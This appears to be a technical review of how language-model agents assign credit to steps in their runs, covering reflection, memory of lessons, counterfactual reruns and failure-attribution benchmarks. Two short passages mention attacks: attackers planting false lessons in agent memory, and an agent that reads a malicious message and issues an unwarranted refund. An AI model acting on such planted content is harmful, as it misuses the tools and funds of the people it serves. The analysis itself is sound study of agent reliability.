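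The reflection doesn't show how much each step mattered, for example that the wrong door hurt the agent's result twice as much as the key had helped it. It also doesn't show how strongly one failure should count against a choice, and a model asked for a lesson can supply one even when chance decided the outcome. A policy gradient method makes a small change after each run and averages over many runs. A sentence in the prompt can reverse a decision after a single run, which makes learning fast but a wrong diagnosis harmful.

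### Diagnosis or just another attempt?

Reflexion retries only the tasks it failed, so the number it solves can rise even if the reflections are useless. Shinn and colleagues ran several controls for this. In ALFWorld, an agent that retried without reflecting stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, agents that retried without reflecting never solved a question they had failed on the first attempt.

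In a stricter control, the agent could reread its previous failed attempt but had no reflection. Adding the reflection raised accuracy by another 8 percentage points on 100 questions, so the written diagnosis helped beyond what rereading alone did.

For programming, they separated reflection from feedback on 50 hard problems in the language Rust:

| Agent runs its own tests | Agent reflects | Problems solved |
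|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Each 8-point difference is only four problems, but the pattern makes sense. Without tests, the agent couldn't tell whether its program already worked, and it broke correct ones. When it had tests but didn't reflect, it found errors but failed to fix them.

Bad feedback can also cancel the benefit. On MBPP, a set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77.1%, below the 80.1% that GPT-4 reached in one try. About 16% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, so the agent stopped too early on those. In WebShop, reflection brought no clear improvement after four attempts. A weaker open model solved 26% of programming problems with or without reflection.

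The later research that Tayal and colleagues review supports the same conclusion. Self-criticism works poorly when the critic has the same blind spots as the agent, especially in smaller models. Test results, search results and separately trained critics make the criticism more reliable, but a model can still receive accurate feedback, such as a correct error message, and misidentify the cause of the failure.

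### Lessons that outlast the task

The lesson "open the south door" helps only in the same room. If the next room's exit is to the north, the useful lesson is "read the sign".

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) builds a list of such general lessons. Its agent practises on training tasks, using Reflexion to retry its failures. GPT-4 then compares a failed and a successful run of the same task, or looks for habits that several successful runs share. It can add a lesson to the list, edit one, or vote one up or down. A new lesson starts with a score of two, gains a point for each upvote or edit, loses one for each downvote, and is deleted at zero. On a new task, the agent sees the whole list and a few successful runs of similar tasks.

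ExpeL answered 39% of HotpotQA questions in one attempt, compared with 28% for the same agent without lessons or past runs, and 40% for Reflexion after three retries. In ALFWorld, ExpeL succeeded on 59% of tasks, compared with 40% for the agent without lessons or past runs and 54% for Reflexion. Lessons alone did better than past runs alone on HotpotQA (36% to 31%), but worse in ALFWorld (50% to 55%), where an agent can often copy the actions of an earlier success.

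In one ablation, GPT-4 wrote the lessons from the agent's own reflections as well as its runs, and HotpotQA accuracy fell from 39% to 29%, almost the score without any learning. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some reflections contained invented explanations.

In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an agent writes different kinds of lessons from successful and failed runs. The agent's own model first judges whether the run succeeded, without a reference answer. After a success, the model is told to explain why the run worked and which strategies would transfer. After a failure, it is told to explain what went wrong and how to prevent it. Each run yields at most three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. Before a new task, the agent retrieves lessons from similar past tasks.

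On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, this raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real software issues, it rose from 34.2% to 38.8%. The shopping tasks in WebArena show where the gain came from:

| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory, one attempt | 39.0% |
| No memory, best of five attempts | 42.2% |
| Lessons from successes only | 46.5% |
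| Lessons from successes and failures | 49.7% |

Lessons from other tasks helped more than four extra attempts at the same task. Including failed runs added 3.2 points here, but when the researchers added them to an older method designed for successful runs, its success rate fell from 44.4% to 42.2%. Failed runs seem to help only when a method has specific instructions for using them.

A mistaken lesson in memory can do harm for longer than a mistaken reflection, because it affects every task that retrieves it. Tayal and colleagues warn that bad memories spread errors, that lessons become outdated, and that an attacker can plant false ones. ExpeL can remove bad lessons by vote. ReasoningBank only adds lessons, and its judge was right about 72.7% of the shopping runs, so more than a quarter got the wrong set of instructions. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality and found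 little difference between 70% and 90% accuracy, although perfect labels worked best. Written lessons also have a practical advantage over weights, because a person can read them and delete the harmful ones.

### Retroformer: training the writer

In Reflexion, nothing teaches the model to write better reflections. Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Retroformer*, train a separate 7-billion-parameter model to write them, while the agent, GPT-3 or GPT-4, stays fixed. The reward for a reflection is the change in return from one attempt to the next:

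$$r = G_{i+1} - G_i$$

A reflection on a failed attempt receives a reward of 1 if it leads to success and 0 if it leads to another failure. The reward therefore depends on the effect of the diagnosis, not on how convincing it sounds.

Plausible reflections can be useless. An agent was asked which Teen Titans spinoff series an actress had worked on, and it wrongly answered with both "Teen Titans" and "Teen Titans Go!". An untrained model's reflection gave the steps of the failed run as the new plan, so the agent repeated them. The trained model's reflection included the detail the agent had missed, that the answer should be the spinoff.

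The table shows success rates with GPT-3 as the agent, using the larger of two trained versions.

| Task | No reflection | Reflexion, one retry | Retroformer, one retry | Reflexion, four retries | Retroformer, four retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 34% | 42% | 48% | 50% | 54% |
| ALFWorld | 62.7% | 76.9% | 97.8% | 84.3% | 100% |
| WebShop | 33% | 35% | 34% | 35% | 36% |

Both methods used the same agent and the same number of retries, so the difference has to come from what the reflections contained. This is better evidence than a comparison with no reflection, where any added text might change the agent's actions. But the trained model learned from other tasks in the same environments, so some of the gain may come from general hints about ALFWorld rather than a better diagnosis of the failed run.

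### RICOL: turning advice into advantages

Reflections take up space in the prompt and stop helping the agent once they are removed. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) converts them into numbers that can be used to train the weights. Its method, RICOL, also appears in Chen's 2025 Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, *Towards Efficient Multi-Agent and Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*.

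For each step of a finished run, a second model reads what followed and writes advice for that situation. RICOL then adds this advice, f, to the agent's prompt and measures how the probability of each possible action changes:

$$\hat A(s,a) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s, f)}{\pi(a \mid s)} + \log Z(s)\right]$$

Z(s) is a normalizing term that shifts all actions in a state equally, and β sets the scale. RICOL averages the result over several runs and trains the agent towards the actions that the advice favours. RELACE makes a similar comparison but adds the outcome, instead of advice, to the prompt.

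Suppose the advice "take the key" raises the probability that the model takes the key from 0.5 to 0.9. The log ratios of the new probabilities to the old ones are 0.59 for taking the key and −1.61 for leaving it. Shifted to average zero, as true advantages do, they become +1.10 and −1.10. The signs are right, but the size depends on how readily the model follows advice. The true values are +0.4 and −0.4, which would require a β of about 0.36.

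The paper proves that the log-ratio between any two policies corresponds to an advantage under some reward function. The theorem would also hold for advice to leave the key behind, so it doesn't show that this reward is the one the task gives.

The experiments are therefore more informative than the proof. In one, the researchers used a ten-cell corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other, where they could calculate the true advantages. RICOL's estimates from about 10 runs were as accurate as Monte Carlo estimates from about 1,000. The test favours a language model, which has prior knowledge of what keys are for, but it is one of the few that directly compare verbal credit with known values.

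The researchers also tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, with GPT-4o mini giving the advice. RICOL needed about a tenth as many environment steps as PPO with a language model of the same size, though this comparison doesn't count the calls to GPT-4o mini. Reflexion improved quickly at first and then levelled off. A second stage of RICOL's training used the real rewards, so its final success rates don't come from advice alone.

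In one BabyAI task, the researchers replaced the written advice with simple messages to keep or change an action, and RICOL still learned when only 70% of the messages were correct. Each update moves the policy only part of the way towards the advice, which limits the damage from a single mistake. RICOL has to list every possible action in its exact form, which is easy with BabyAI's six actions, but an agent that writes code would need to sample actions instead.

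### Training on the explanation alone

*Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses written reflections for training without converting them into numbers. In its method, ROFT (retrospection-only fine-tuning), a coding agent attempts a task and then writes several explanations of what happened. Training teaches the same model to predict the words of these explanations, with the run as context. It never directly reinforces or penalizes an action. The agent's next attempt includes no written lesson, so any benefit has to come from the changed weights.

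A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with ROFT solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified after 20 updates, up from 44.2% before training. GRPO reached 48.0% after 40 updates. On a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, GRPO scored 25.3%, while the paper gives ROFT's score as 26.8% in its abstract and 29.0% in its results. ROFT's lead on SWE-bench Verified is only six tasks. Its clearer advantage is speed, since 40 updates took 4.3 hours with ROFT and 8.3 hours with GRPO.

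ROFT did equally well when the explanations didn't draw on the final verdict, which suggests that the agent can learn from what it observed along the way, including the results of its own tests. The content of the explanations also affected later runs. When the prompt asked how the agent could have solved a task more directly, those runs had 13% fewer turns, although nothing in the training penalized length.

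ROFT can also learn from groups in which every run fails, where GRPO has no signal. Two tasks that the original model had failed 64 times out of 64 reached success rates of 1.75% and 3.29% during training. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with a constant success rate of 1.75% would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time. On a third task, the success rate rose from about 3% (2 of 64 runs) to 12%.

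To see whether the explanations assigned credit to actions, Light and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra label the turns in old runs as correct or incorrect. After ten updates, ROFT raised the probability of 32% of the correct turns and 21% of the incorrect ones. GRPO raised 44% and 45%, so it barely distinguished between the two. The researchers had no independent check of the model's labels.

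## Testing credit by changing a step and running the agent again

Light and colleagues used a language model to label which turns were correct. One way to check such labels is to return to a turn, have the agent take a different action, let it finish, and see whether the outcome changes. One view is that only this kind of intervention shows what a step caused. Zhang comes close to that view, ranking reruns from a restored state as the strongest evidence. Logged runs can also support causal claims, but only under explicit assumptions. Zhang treats scores from critics, judges and probability ratios as proxies until someone checks them against reruns, though a proxy can still be useful for training.

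### The causal contrast

Zhang defines the credit of a step as a difference between two versions of the run:

$$\Delta(q;\rho) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau^{a}) - R(\tau^{a'}) \mid z,\; a' \sim q,\; \rho\right]$$

Here z is the complete state just before the step, a is the action the agent took, and a′ is a reference action drawn from a stated distribution q. The symbol ρ stands for the rules that apply after the step, including the policy that continues the run, the step limit, the scoring and the treatment of randomness. Both versions start from the same z and follow the same ρ.

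The result depends on the reference action, as in the earlier example of the key. Zhang proved that the average difference between paired reruns is an unbiased estimate of the contrast if the reruns restore the same state, both actions are possible in that state, and both branches follow the same rules afterwards. The estimate doesn't require a model of how the environment works.

Comparing logged runs requires stronger assumptions than changing a step and running the agent again. Among runs with the same recorded state, the agent's choice of action must be unrelated to how well each action would have worked, and the agent must take each action in some of those runs.

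### Why a log can hide even the sign

Zhang also proved that text, actions and outcomes are not always enough to determine the sign of a step's credit. Suppose an agent faces two doors and a signal light that is equally likely to be red or blue. The agent always opens the door that matches the light, and it always succeeds. The log records the door and the score but omits the light.

The table shows two possible worlds that would both produce this log.

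| Light | Door opened | Score | Score of the other door in world A | Score of the other door in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue | Blue | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, the red door always works and the blue door works half the time, so choosing red over blue is worth +0.5. In world B, the same choice is worth −0.5. The two worlds produce identical logs, so a critic or judge that reads only the log can't tell them apart, however many runs it sees. A single rerun can distinguish them by restoring a run with a red light and having the agent open the blue door.

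The proof depends on the agent reacting to something the log omits, such as an image. If the log contains everything the agent saw, comparing enough runs with identical histories still gives the right average. But long agent histories rarely repeat word for word, so few such comparisons are possible.

### Restoring the moment before a step

The easiest way to return to an earlier step is to feed the conversation up to that point back into the model. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) notes that this doesn't restore the environment. If the agent deleted a file at step 8, the file must be put back before a rerun from step 5.

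*SPROUT* (2026), a training system for software agents, saves the whole filesystem and the matching conversation after each turn. To restore a turn, it starts a fresh virtual machine from the saved files. This works because the system forbids background processes, so nothing important exists only in memory. *DeltaBox* (2026) also saves running processes, and it can return to a checkpoint within milliseconds or start many copies from it.

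*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) rebuilds the state by repeating all earlier actions and checks that every observation matches the record byte for byte. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran each software task three times and kept 3,472 that behaved deterministically.

The language model's output can also vary between reruns, because servers process many requests together and the mix of requests slightly changes how the numbers round. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured the effect on credit for single tokens in school maths problems, choosing tokens where the model was nearly undecided between two options. Matteson estimated each token's credit by continuing from the model's saved internal state, repeated the measurement with the same random seeds, and then fed the text back in from scratch.

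The two identical measurements disagreed about whether credit was positive, zero or negative for 9–23% of the tokens where at least one found an effect. Feeding the text back in raised the disagreement by another 14–28 percentage points. Most changes were between zero and a nonzero value, and the errors were consistent with an average of zero, so they have little effect on credit averaged over many tokens. They matter more when a method picks out a few "critical" tokens. Software that makes the rounding independent of other requests removed all the disagreement in the one set-up Matteson tested it on.

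Side effects are a harder limit. Restoring a checkpoint can't unsend an email or take back a payment, so these experiments need simulated tools.

### Causal Agent Replay

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, built a general tool for such experiments. It treats a run as a structural causal model, in which each state leads to an action, each action to a tool result, and the whole run to a score. The user can make five kinds of change:

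- Resample: have the same policy choose the action again.
- Action: force a particular action.
- Observation: replace a tool's result.
- Context: edit the history before the step.
- Policy: switch to another model from that step onwards.

After the change, the agent makes a new decision at every later step. The tool repeats this several times and reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval. It also reports how often the model repeats its recorded actions in a replay, because hosted models may not repeat them reliably.

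To find the cause of a failure, Shah resamples each step in turn and compares the new outcomes with the recorded one. The problem is that resampling a step also resamples every later step. The table shows the result for two key-and-door runs. In both, the agent picks up the key and takes the detour.

| Step resampled | Chance of success afterwards | Effect in the successful run | Effect in the failed run |
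|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the key | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Takes the detour | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Opens a door | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The detour appears to matter as much as the choice of door, because the agent chooses a door again after it reconsiders the detour. In the failed run, even picking up the key, which was a sound decision, seems to have contributed to the failure.

Shah therefore picks the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero, which is the last point where reconsidering would change the result. In one of Shah's examples, an agent reads a malicious message, decides to give a refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. Once the agent has decided, resampling the refund call changes little, so the rule identifies the decision. In the failed key-and-door run, the rule correctly identifies the choice of the wrong door. But because it finds where the outcome became fixed,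 it can miss the step that contributed most. In the successful run, it again picks the choice of door, although getting the key raised the chance of success more.

A single latest step also can't represent a failure with two joint causes, so the tool includes a Shapley estimator. Shah tested it on a synthetic three-step model that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The estimator gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the third roughly 0, for a total of 0.909 against an exact answer of 0.91. The exact total implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Resampling single steps would then give effects of 0.91 and 0.7, which add up to 1.61 instead of 0.91.

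In another synthetic model, the tool found the one decisive step. Shah validated it only on small synthetic models with known answers, which confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence of the tool's accuracy on real agents.

### Separating a step from later luck

Shah's comparison gives the detour credit because it reruns only the changed version. The recorded outcome is fixed, while later chance events can turn out differently in the rerun. Zhang's contrast instead requires both versions to follow the same rules after the step.

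Canale and Soulis meet this requirement with a placebo. They restore the state before a step, repeat the agent's original action, and let the agent continue five times. They do the same with a replacement action and compare the two success rates. In the key-and-door task, success is 80% whether the agent repeats the detour or skips it, so the detour's effect is zero.

The experiment used 62 failed runs from a simulated shop's back office, selected because the agent rarely recovered when restarted from its first irreversible action. Even so, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time when restarted from random steps with nothing changed. Without a placebo for comparison, a useless diagnosis would have seemed to repair more than a quarter of the failures. Compared with the placebo, the random restarts had practically no effect (−0.6 percentage points).

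*Repair or Resample?* (2026) reports a similar finding from 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems. For all three, simply starting again worked better than adding self-reflection or a critic's advice. A successful retry after advice therefore doesn't show that the advice identified the cause of the failure.

Another solution is to use reruns to estimate the chance of success before and after each step, and credit the step with the change. VinePPO, an earlier method for training reasoning models, does this. In the key-and-door task, it would give the true advantages.

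Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, keep the randomness after the changed step the same in both runs. A language model uses random numbers to choose each token. Their method, TWICE, ties these numbers to the turn, the line and the position in the line, so a rerun uses the same numbers in the same places even if the changed turn is longer. In the key-and-door task, the agent would open the same door with or without the detour, so the difference in outcome would be exactly zero.

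Rerunning with the same random numbers shows whether that particular run would have succeeded with a different choice, while reruns with new random numbers show how often the agent would succeed after that choice. Both give the correct advantage on average, but reusing the random numbers gives less noisy estimates. In the paper's experiments with search agents, the share of credits with the wrong sign fell from 21.7% to 6.9%.

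Shah described shared random numbers as a possible refinement that would be hard to achieve once the texts diverge. If a changed action leads to a completely different conversation, the same random numbers no longer produce similar choices, and much of the advantage disappears. TWICE avoids part of this difficulty because its search tool and grader are deterministic. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* instead keeps chance outcomes the same by replaying recorded events wherever the rerun returns to the recorded state.

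### How many reruns it takes

Testing each step of a 20-step run ten times takes 200 reruns. Each rerun starts at the step being tested, so together they take about as much work as 105 full runs. Adding a placebo at every step would double that work.

Ten reruns can miss a real effect. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time after reconsidering a step, all ten reruns will succeed about one time in nine, and the step will seem to make no difference. Small effects take far more reruns to detect. If one option succeeds 55% of the time and the other 45%, identifying the better one correctly 95% of the time takes about 135 pairs of independent reruns. Surio and colleagues proved that the number of pairs needed grows with one over the square of the effect when the randomness in the reruns is independent. When the paired reruns share the same randomness and reversals are rare, the number grows only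 with one over the effect.

Training methods limit the extra computation by testing only a few steps. Li and colleagues choose at most four steps per run, favouring uncertain decisions and file edits, and rerun each once with a different action. Training took 321 GPU-hours, compared with 188 for GRPO with the same number of ordinary runs. When they gave GRPO the same amount of time, it solved 36.7% of SWE-bench Verified and their method solved 41.7%, so in that setting the reruns were a better use of computation than more GRPO training. A single rerun is too noisy to establish one step's credit, but training can average the errors over thousands of reruns.

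### Deleting a step and replaying the rest

In *TrajEvolve*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask the simpler question of whether the agent could have done without a given step. They delete the step from a successful run and replay the remaining recorded actions. The language model makes no new choices, so the test needs no GPU and has no sampling noise.

The procedure goes through the run from beginning to end:

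1. Delete the next step, along with any later actions that become impossible without it.
2. Replay what is left.
3. If the task still succeeds, label everything just deleted as redundant and leave it out of all later tests.
4. If the task fails, restore the step and label it necessary.

In one ALFWorld run, the agent had to put a clean knife on a side table. It first went to two drawers and opened them, then found the knife on a countertop, cleaned it at the sink and delivered it. Deleting the walk to the first drawer made it impossible to open that drawer, but the task still succeeded, so the method labelled both steps redundant. The second drawer gave the same result. The six steps from the countertop onwards were all necessary.

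The method keeps earlier deletions in place when it tests later steps, because a step may be needed only to undo an earlier one. Suppose an agent opens a cabinet, walks to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes some clothes. Deleting only the return makes the task fail, even though the whole trip was unnecessary. Once the method has deleted the walk to the bathroom, it can delete the return too.

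The drawer searches show a weakness of the test. They were unnecessary because the knife was on the countertop, but the agent didn't know that yet. A fixed replay can't measure the value of information, because the later actions already reflect what the agent learned. For example, if "read the sign" were deleted from a run, the agent would still walk to the correct door. Wen and colleagues therefore label all actions that only gather information as necessary, even useless ones. Opening a drawer changes the environment, so this rule doesn't cover it.

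The method can't test failed runs by deleting steps, because there is no success to preserve. Wen and colleagues train a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier on the labels from successful runs and apply it to failed ones. During the agent's training, necessary steps in successful runs get a bonus. In failed runs, the bonus goes to every step before the first one that is invalid or that the classifier predicts is redundant. On ALFWorld, the classifier matched 95.1% of the replay labels in successful runs. In failed runs, it matched GPT-5.2's judgement on 85.0% of steps, but this only compares two models' judgements, and no steps were deleted to check them.

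The replays took 61 seconds per training iteration on ALFWorld, and the full method took about 1.5 times as long as GRPO. The method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 87.5% to 95.3%. It also trains on shortened and repaired versions of old runs. In tests with a smaller model, removing these runs hurt performance more than removing the step credit did.

### Substituting a better action

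*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the mistake that ruined a failed run. A language model reads the run, the error messages and the correct solution. Working forward from the first step, it proposes a small correction to one action at a time, and the agents redo everything after that action. The first correction that leads to success marks the "decisive error". The method also corrupts one action in a successful run and keeps the result if the run then fails. The two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled failures, which the researchers used to train an 8-billion-parameter model to find errors without reruns.

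The published algorithm reruns each correction only once and has no placebo, so chance successes can bias the label towards early steps. In the failed key-and-door run, the first action, picking up the key, was correct. If the language model proposes the same action as a correction, the agent gets another try at the door and succeeds 80% of the time. The method would therefore usually label the pickup as the mistake and stop before testing the door.

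Even when luck plays no part, a correction that rescues the run may not be at the source of the problem. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 would repair the run, and so would entering the right amount at step 40. Zhang and colleagues would choose step 5 because it is earlier. Shah's rule would choose step 40 if reconsidering there still rescued the run. Canale and Soulis accept either step.

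### Different changes answer different questions

The table applies four kinds of change to the successful key-and-door run.

| Change | Question | Key | Detour | Right door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample the step and compare with the recorded score | How likely is the success to be lost if the agent decides again from here? | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Resample the step and compare with reruns that keep it | Was the choice better than the agent's average choice? | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
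| Force the opposite choice and compare with reruns that keep the original | Was it better than this alternative? | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Delete the step and replay the other actions | Did the recorded sequence need it? | yes | no | yes |

A useful step can appear to contribute nothing in any of these tests if something else would have had the same effect, as with the two identical keys in the discussion of leave-one-out. Because TrajEvolve deletes steps cumulatively, it would label the first key redundant and the second necessary purely because of their order.

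When the agent continues freely, its ability to recover has the same effect. Suppose an agent that reaches the door without a key always goes back for one. Forcing it to skip the pickup then barely changes the outcome, so picking up the key gets almost no credit. This is correct if the question is whether success depended on taking the key at that moment, but it doesn't show that the agent needed a key. Testing combinations of steps, as Shapley methods do, can show this but requires many more reruns.

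## How often does assigned credit find the step that mattered?

Because reruns take a lot of compute, most researchers check assigned credit against labels that people added after reading the log, or against an assessment from another language model. Only a few have compared it with the effect of changing a step and rerunning.

These measures can disagree. Suppose an agent sends a malformed search query and corrects it on the next turn. A person and a language model may both mark the query as an error, yet a rerun without it would probably end the same way. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that annotators can consistently call a step defective even if it has no identifiable effect on the outcome.

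### Human labels: Who&When

The best-known set of human labels is Who&When, which Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent language-model systems. For each run, annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. They chose that step by reading the run, without testing whether correcting it would change the outcome. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) also objects that the reference answers in Who&When and several later benchmarks are all judgements.

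The benchmark tests three ways for a model to find the step with the decisive error. The model can read the whole log and name the step, judge each step in order, or repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contains the error. The best method named the right agent in just over half of the runs, but the right step in only about 14%. The short logs average nine steps and the long ones 29, so a random guess would be right about 11% of the time on a typical short log and 3% on a typical long one.

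Finding the step that mattered is difficult partly because the logs record what the agents wrote but not the prompts and context they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such logs.

### Fuller logs and newer models

Chen and colleagues collected 220 new failures from three agent systems, along with every input, the agents' configurations and an environment for reruns. A model that read only the agents' outputs found the labelled step 16% of the time, and one that read the full log found it 28% of the time. An agent that could search the full log reached 30%, and one that could also rerun the system from suspected steps reached 33%. The method with reruns named the responsible agent about 67% of the time.

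Early mistakes were harder to find than late ones in Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several specialists. Accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, while a late error often leaves an obvious contradiction nearby.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested recent models on the original Who&When logs:

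| Model | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 61.9% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 67.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 67.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 82.1% |

This is a large improvement on the 2025 results, but the best model still missed the labelled step in nearly half of the short logs and three-fifths of the long ones. The percentages imply that the test used only 63 short and 28 long logs, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

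Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models' internal activations contain information about the labelled step that is missing from their answers. They used seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, whose activations they could read. They recorded the activations at the last token of each step in a log, then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to recognize the labelled step. With the best of three prompts, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model named the right step in 14% of the short logs and 7% of the long ones. The probe found it in 48% of the short logs, close to the accuracy of GPT-5.6's answers, and 29% of the long ones. The probe was more accurate than the best prompt for every model on both sets of logs.

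They then tried to get this information into the model's answer. Some attention heads tend to focus on the mistaken step, and others strongly influence the step number the model writes. Feeding the first group's majority choice into the second raised the Qwen model's accuracy to 30% on short logs and 11% on long ones. This technique, which they call grafting, also beat the best prompt in every case.

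The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled runs and the prompted model was given none. Some of the probe's success may come from learning which kinds of steps annotators usually mark, rather than from information in the model that its prompted answers leave out.

### FAULT: turning a self-diagnosis into penalties

A wrong diagnosis matters more when a training method acts on it. In *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent diagnoses its own finished runs, and training penalizes the steps it cites. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-5.6 Sol reads early runs and their outcomes. For each error, it records the type, the step and an exact quotation from that step. A program rejects any entry whose quotation doesn't appear in the cited step. The remaining entries yield a fixed list of error types, and the agent's model learns to write diagnoses in the same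 form.

During training, the method, called FAULT, works in three stages:

1. The agent reads its run and the outcome, and writes three diagnoses.
2. A regression compares successful and failed runs of the same task and sets a price for each error type. The more strongly a type goes with failure, the higher its price. Types that don't go with failure cost nothing.
3. The method computes a total penalty P for the run from the prices and the number of errors per step, then divides it among the cited steps.

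If h_t is the summed price of the errors cited at step t, the penalty for that step is

$$\delta_t = P\,\frac{h_t}{\sum_r h_r}$$

P can be at most 90% of the difference between success and failure. A step's score is the run's outcome minus δ_t, and its advantage is that score minus the average score of all steps in the group of runs. Like GiGPO, FAULT also compares steps taken from similar states.

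Suppose every run in a group picks up the key, takes the detour and opens the wrong door, and each diagnosis assigns a penalty of 0.3 to opening the door. GRPO gets no learning signal from this group. With FAULT, the average penalty is 0.1 per step, so the first comparison gives opening the door −0.2 and the other two steps +0.1 each. Picking up the key gets positive credit even though the run failed, but so does the useless detour.

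In about 60% of the ALFWorld training groups, all the outcomes were identical. By Zhu and colleagues' measure, FAULT got a usable signal from 95% of all groups, compared with 72% for GiGPO and 41% for GRPO. FAULT's figure is 85% if the measure counts the penalties applied in training instead of the raw diagnostic scores.

The table shows success rates with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. SEED is a rival method that trains the agent on lessons written in hindsight.

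| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3% | 55.1% | 39.7% |
| GiGPO | 73.9% | 50.4% | 40.8% |
| GRPO after learning to diagnose | 71.6% | 66.4% | 45.7% |
| GiGPO after learning to diagnose | 80.6% | 68.0% | 46.5% |
| SEED | 84.3% | 74.2% | 44.4% |
| FAULT | 91.0% | 71.5% | 43.8% |

Learning to write diagnoses accounts for much of the gain over plain GRPO. From the same starting model, FAULT beat GiGPO by 10.4 points in ALFWorld and 3.5 in WebShop, but did worse on search questions, where runs have at most four steps. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, FAULT solved 68.7% of ALFWorld tasks and SEED solved 65.7%. An earlier version that spread the penalty over the whole run reached 77.6% with the larger model, but it also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much choosing steps helped.

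To check where the penalties fell, Zhu and colleagues took 300 failed runs from FAULT's training and 300 from GiGPO's. They had another language model, Qwen3.8-Max, mark the earliest step in each run whose correction would most likely have led to success, without showing it the penalties. The most heavily penalized step matched the one Qwen marked in 82 of the FAULT runs and 21 of the GiGPO runs. Every run had 30 steps, so random choices would match in about 10 of 300. When steps one away also counted as matches, the rates were 34.1% for FAULT, 11.9% for GiGPO and 9.9% for random choices.

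This is agreement between two language models that both look through a log for something resembling a mistake, so they may share the same wrong ideas about what matters. GiGPO doesn't look for mistakes, and its heaviest penalty typically came five steps after the step the judge marked. Only a rerun could show which of the two steps had the greater effect. The paper states that no one verified the judge's labels by hand or with reruns. In a second labelling of 48 runs, the new label was within one step of the old one 75% of the time.

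### Comparisons with replayed interventions

Few researchers have compared a credit score with the measured effect of changing a step. The comparison for RREDCoT covers segments of reasoning, and the one for RICOL covers a ten-cell corridor. The most direct evidence for language-model agents in a longer task comes from *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026).

Zhang tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent in ALFWorld. At each tested step, Zhang restored the history, took either the original action or one of four alternatives, and let the agent continue. The step's measured credit was the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the alternatives. Zhang compared this credit with labels of −1, 0 or 1 from a 72-billion-parameter judge and with a hindsight score adapted from HCAPO. The table gives the rank correlation within a run, which is 1 if two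 measures put the steps in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| Score | Reruns per action | Median rank correlation | Interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 3 | 0.114 | 0.027 to 0.168 | 32 |
| Hindsight score | 3 | 0.019 | −0.109 to 0.081 | 37 |
| Judge | 16 | 0.775 | 0 to 0.775 | 13 |
| Hindsight score | 16 | 0.200 | −0.316 to 0.600 | 23 |

With three reruns, the judge's scores agreed slightly with the measured effects, and the hindsight score showed no detectable agreement. The figures for 16 reruns look better, but the judge's interval still includes zero. These figures also come from only four steps per run and leave out every run where all the scores or all the measured effects were tied.

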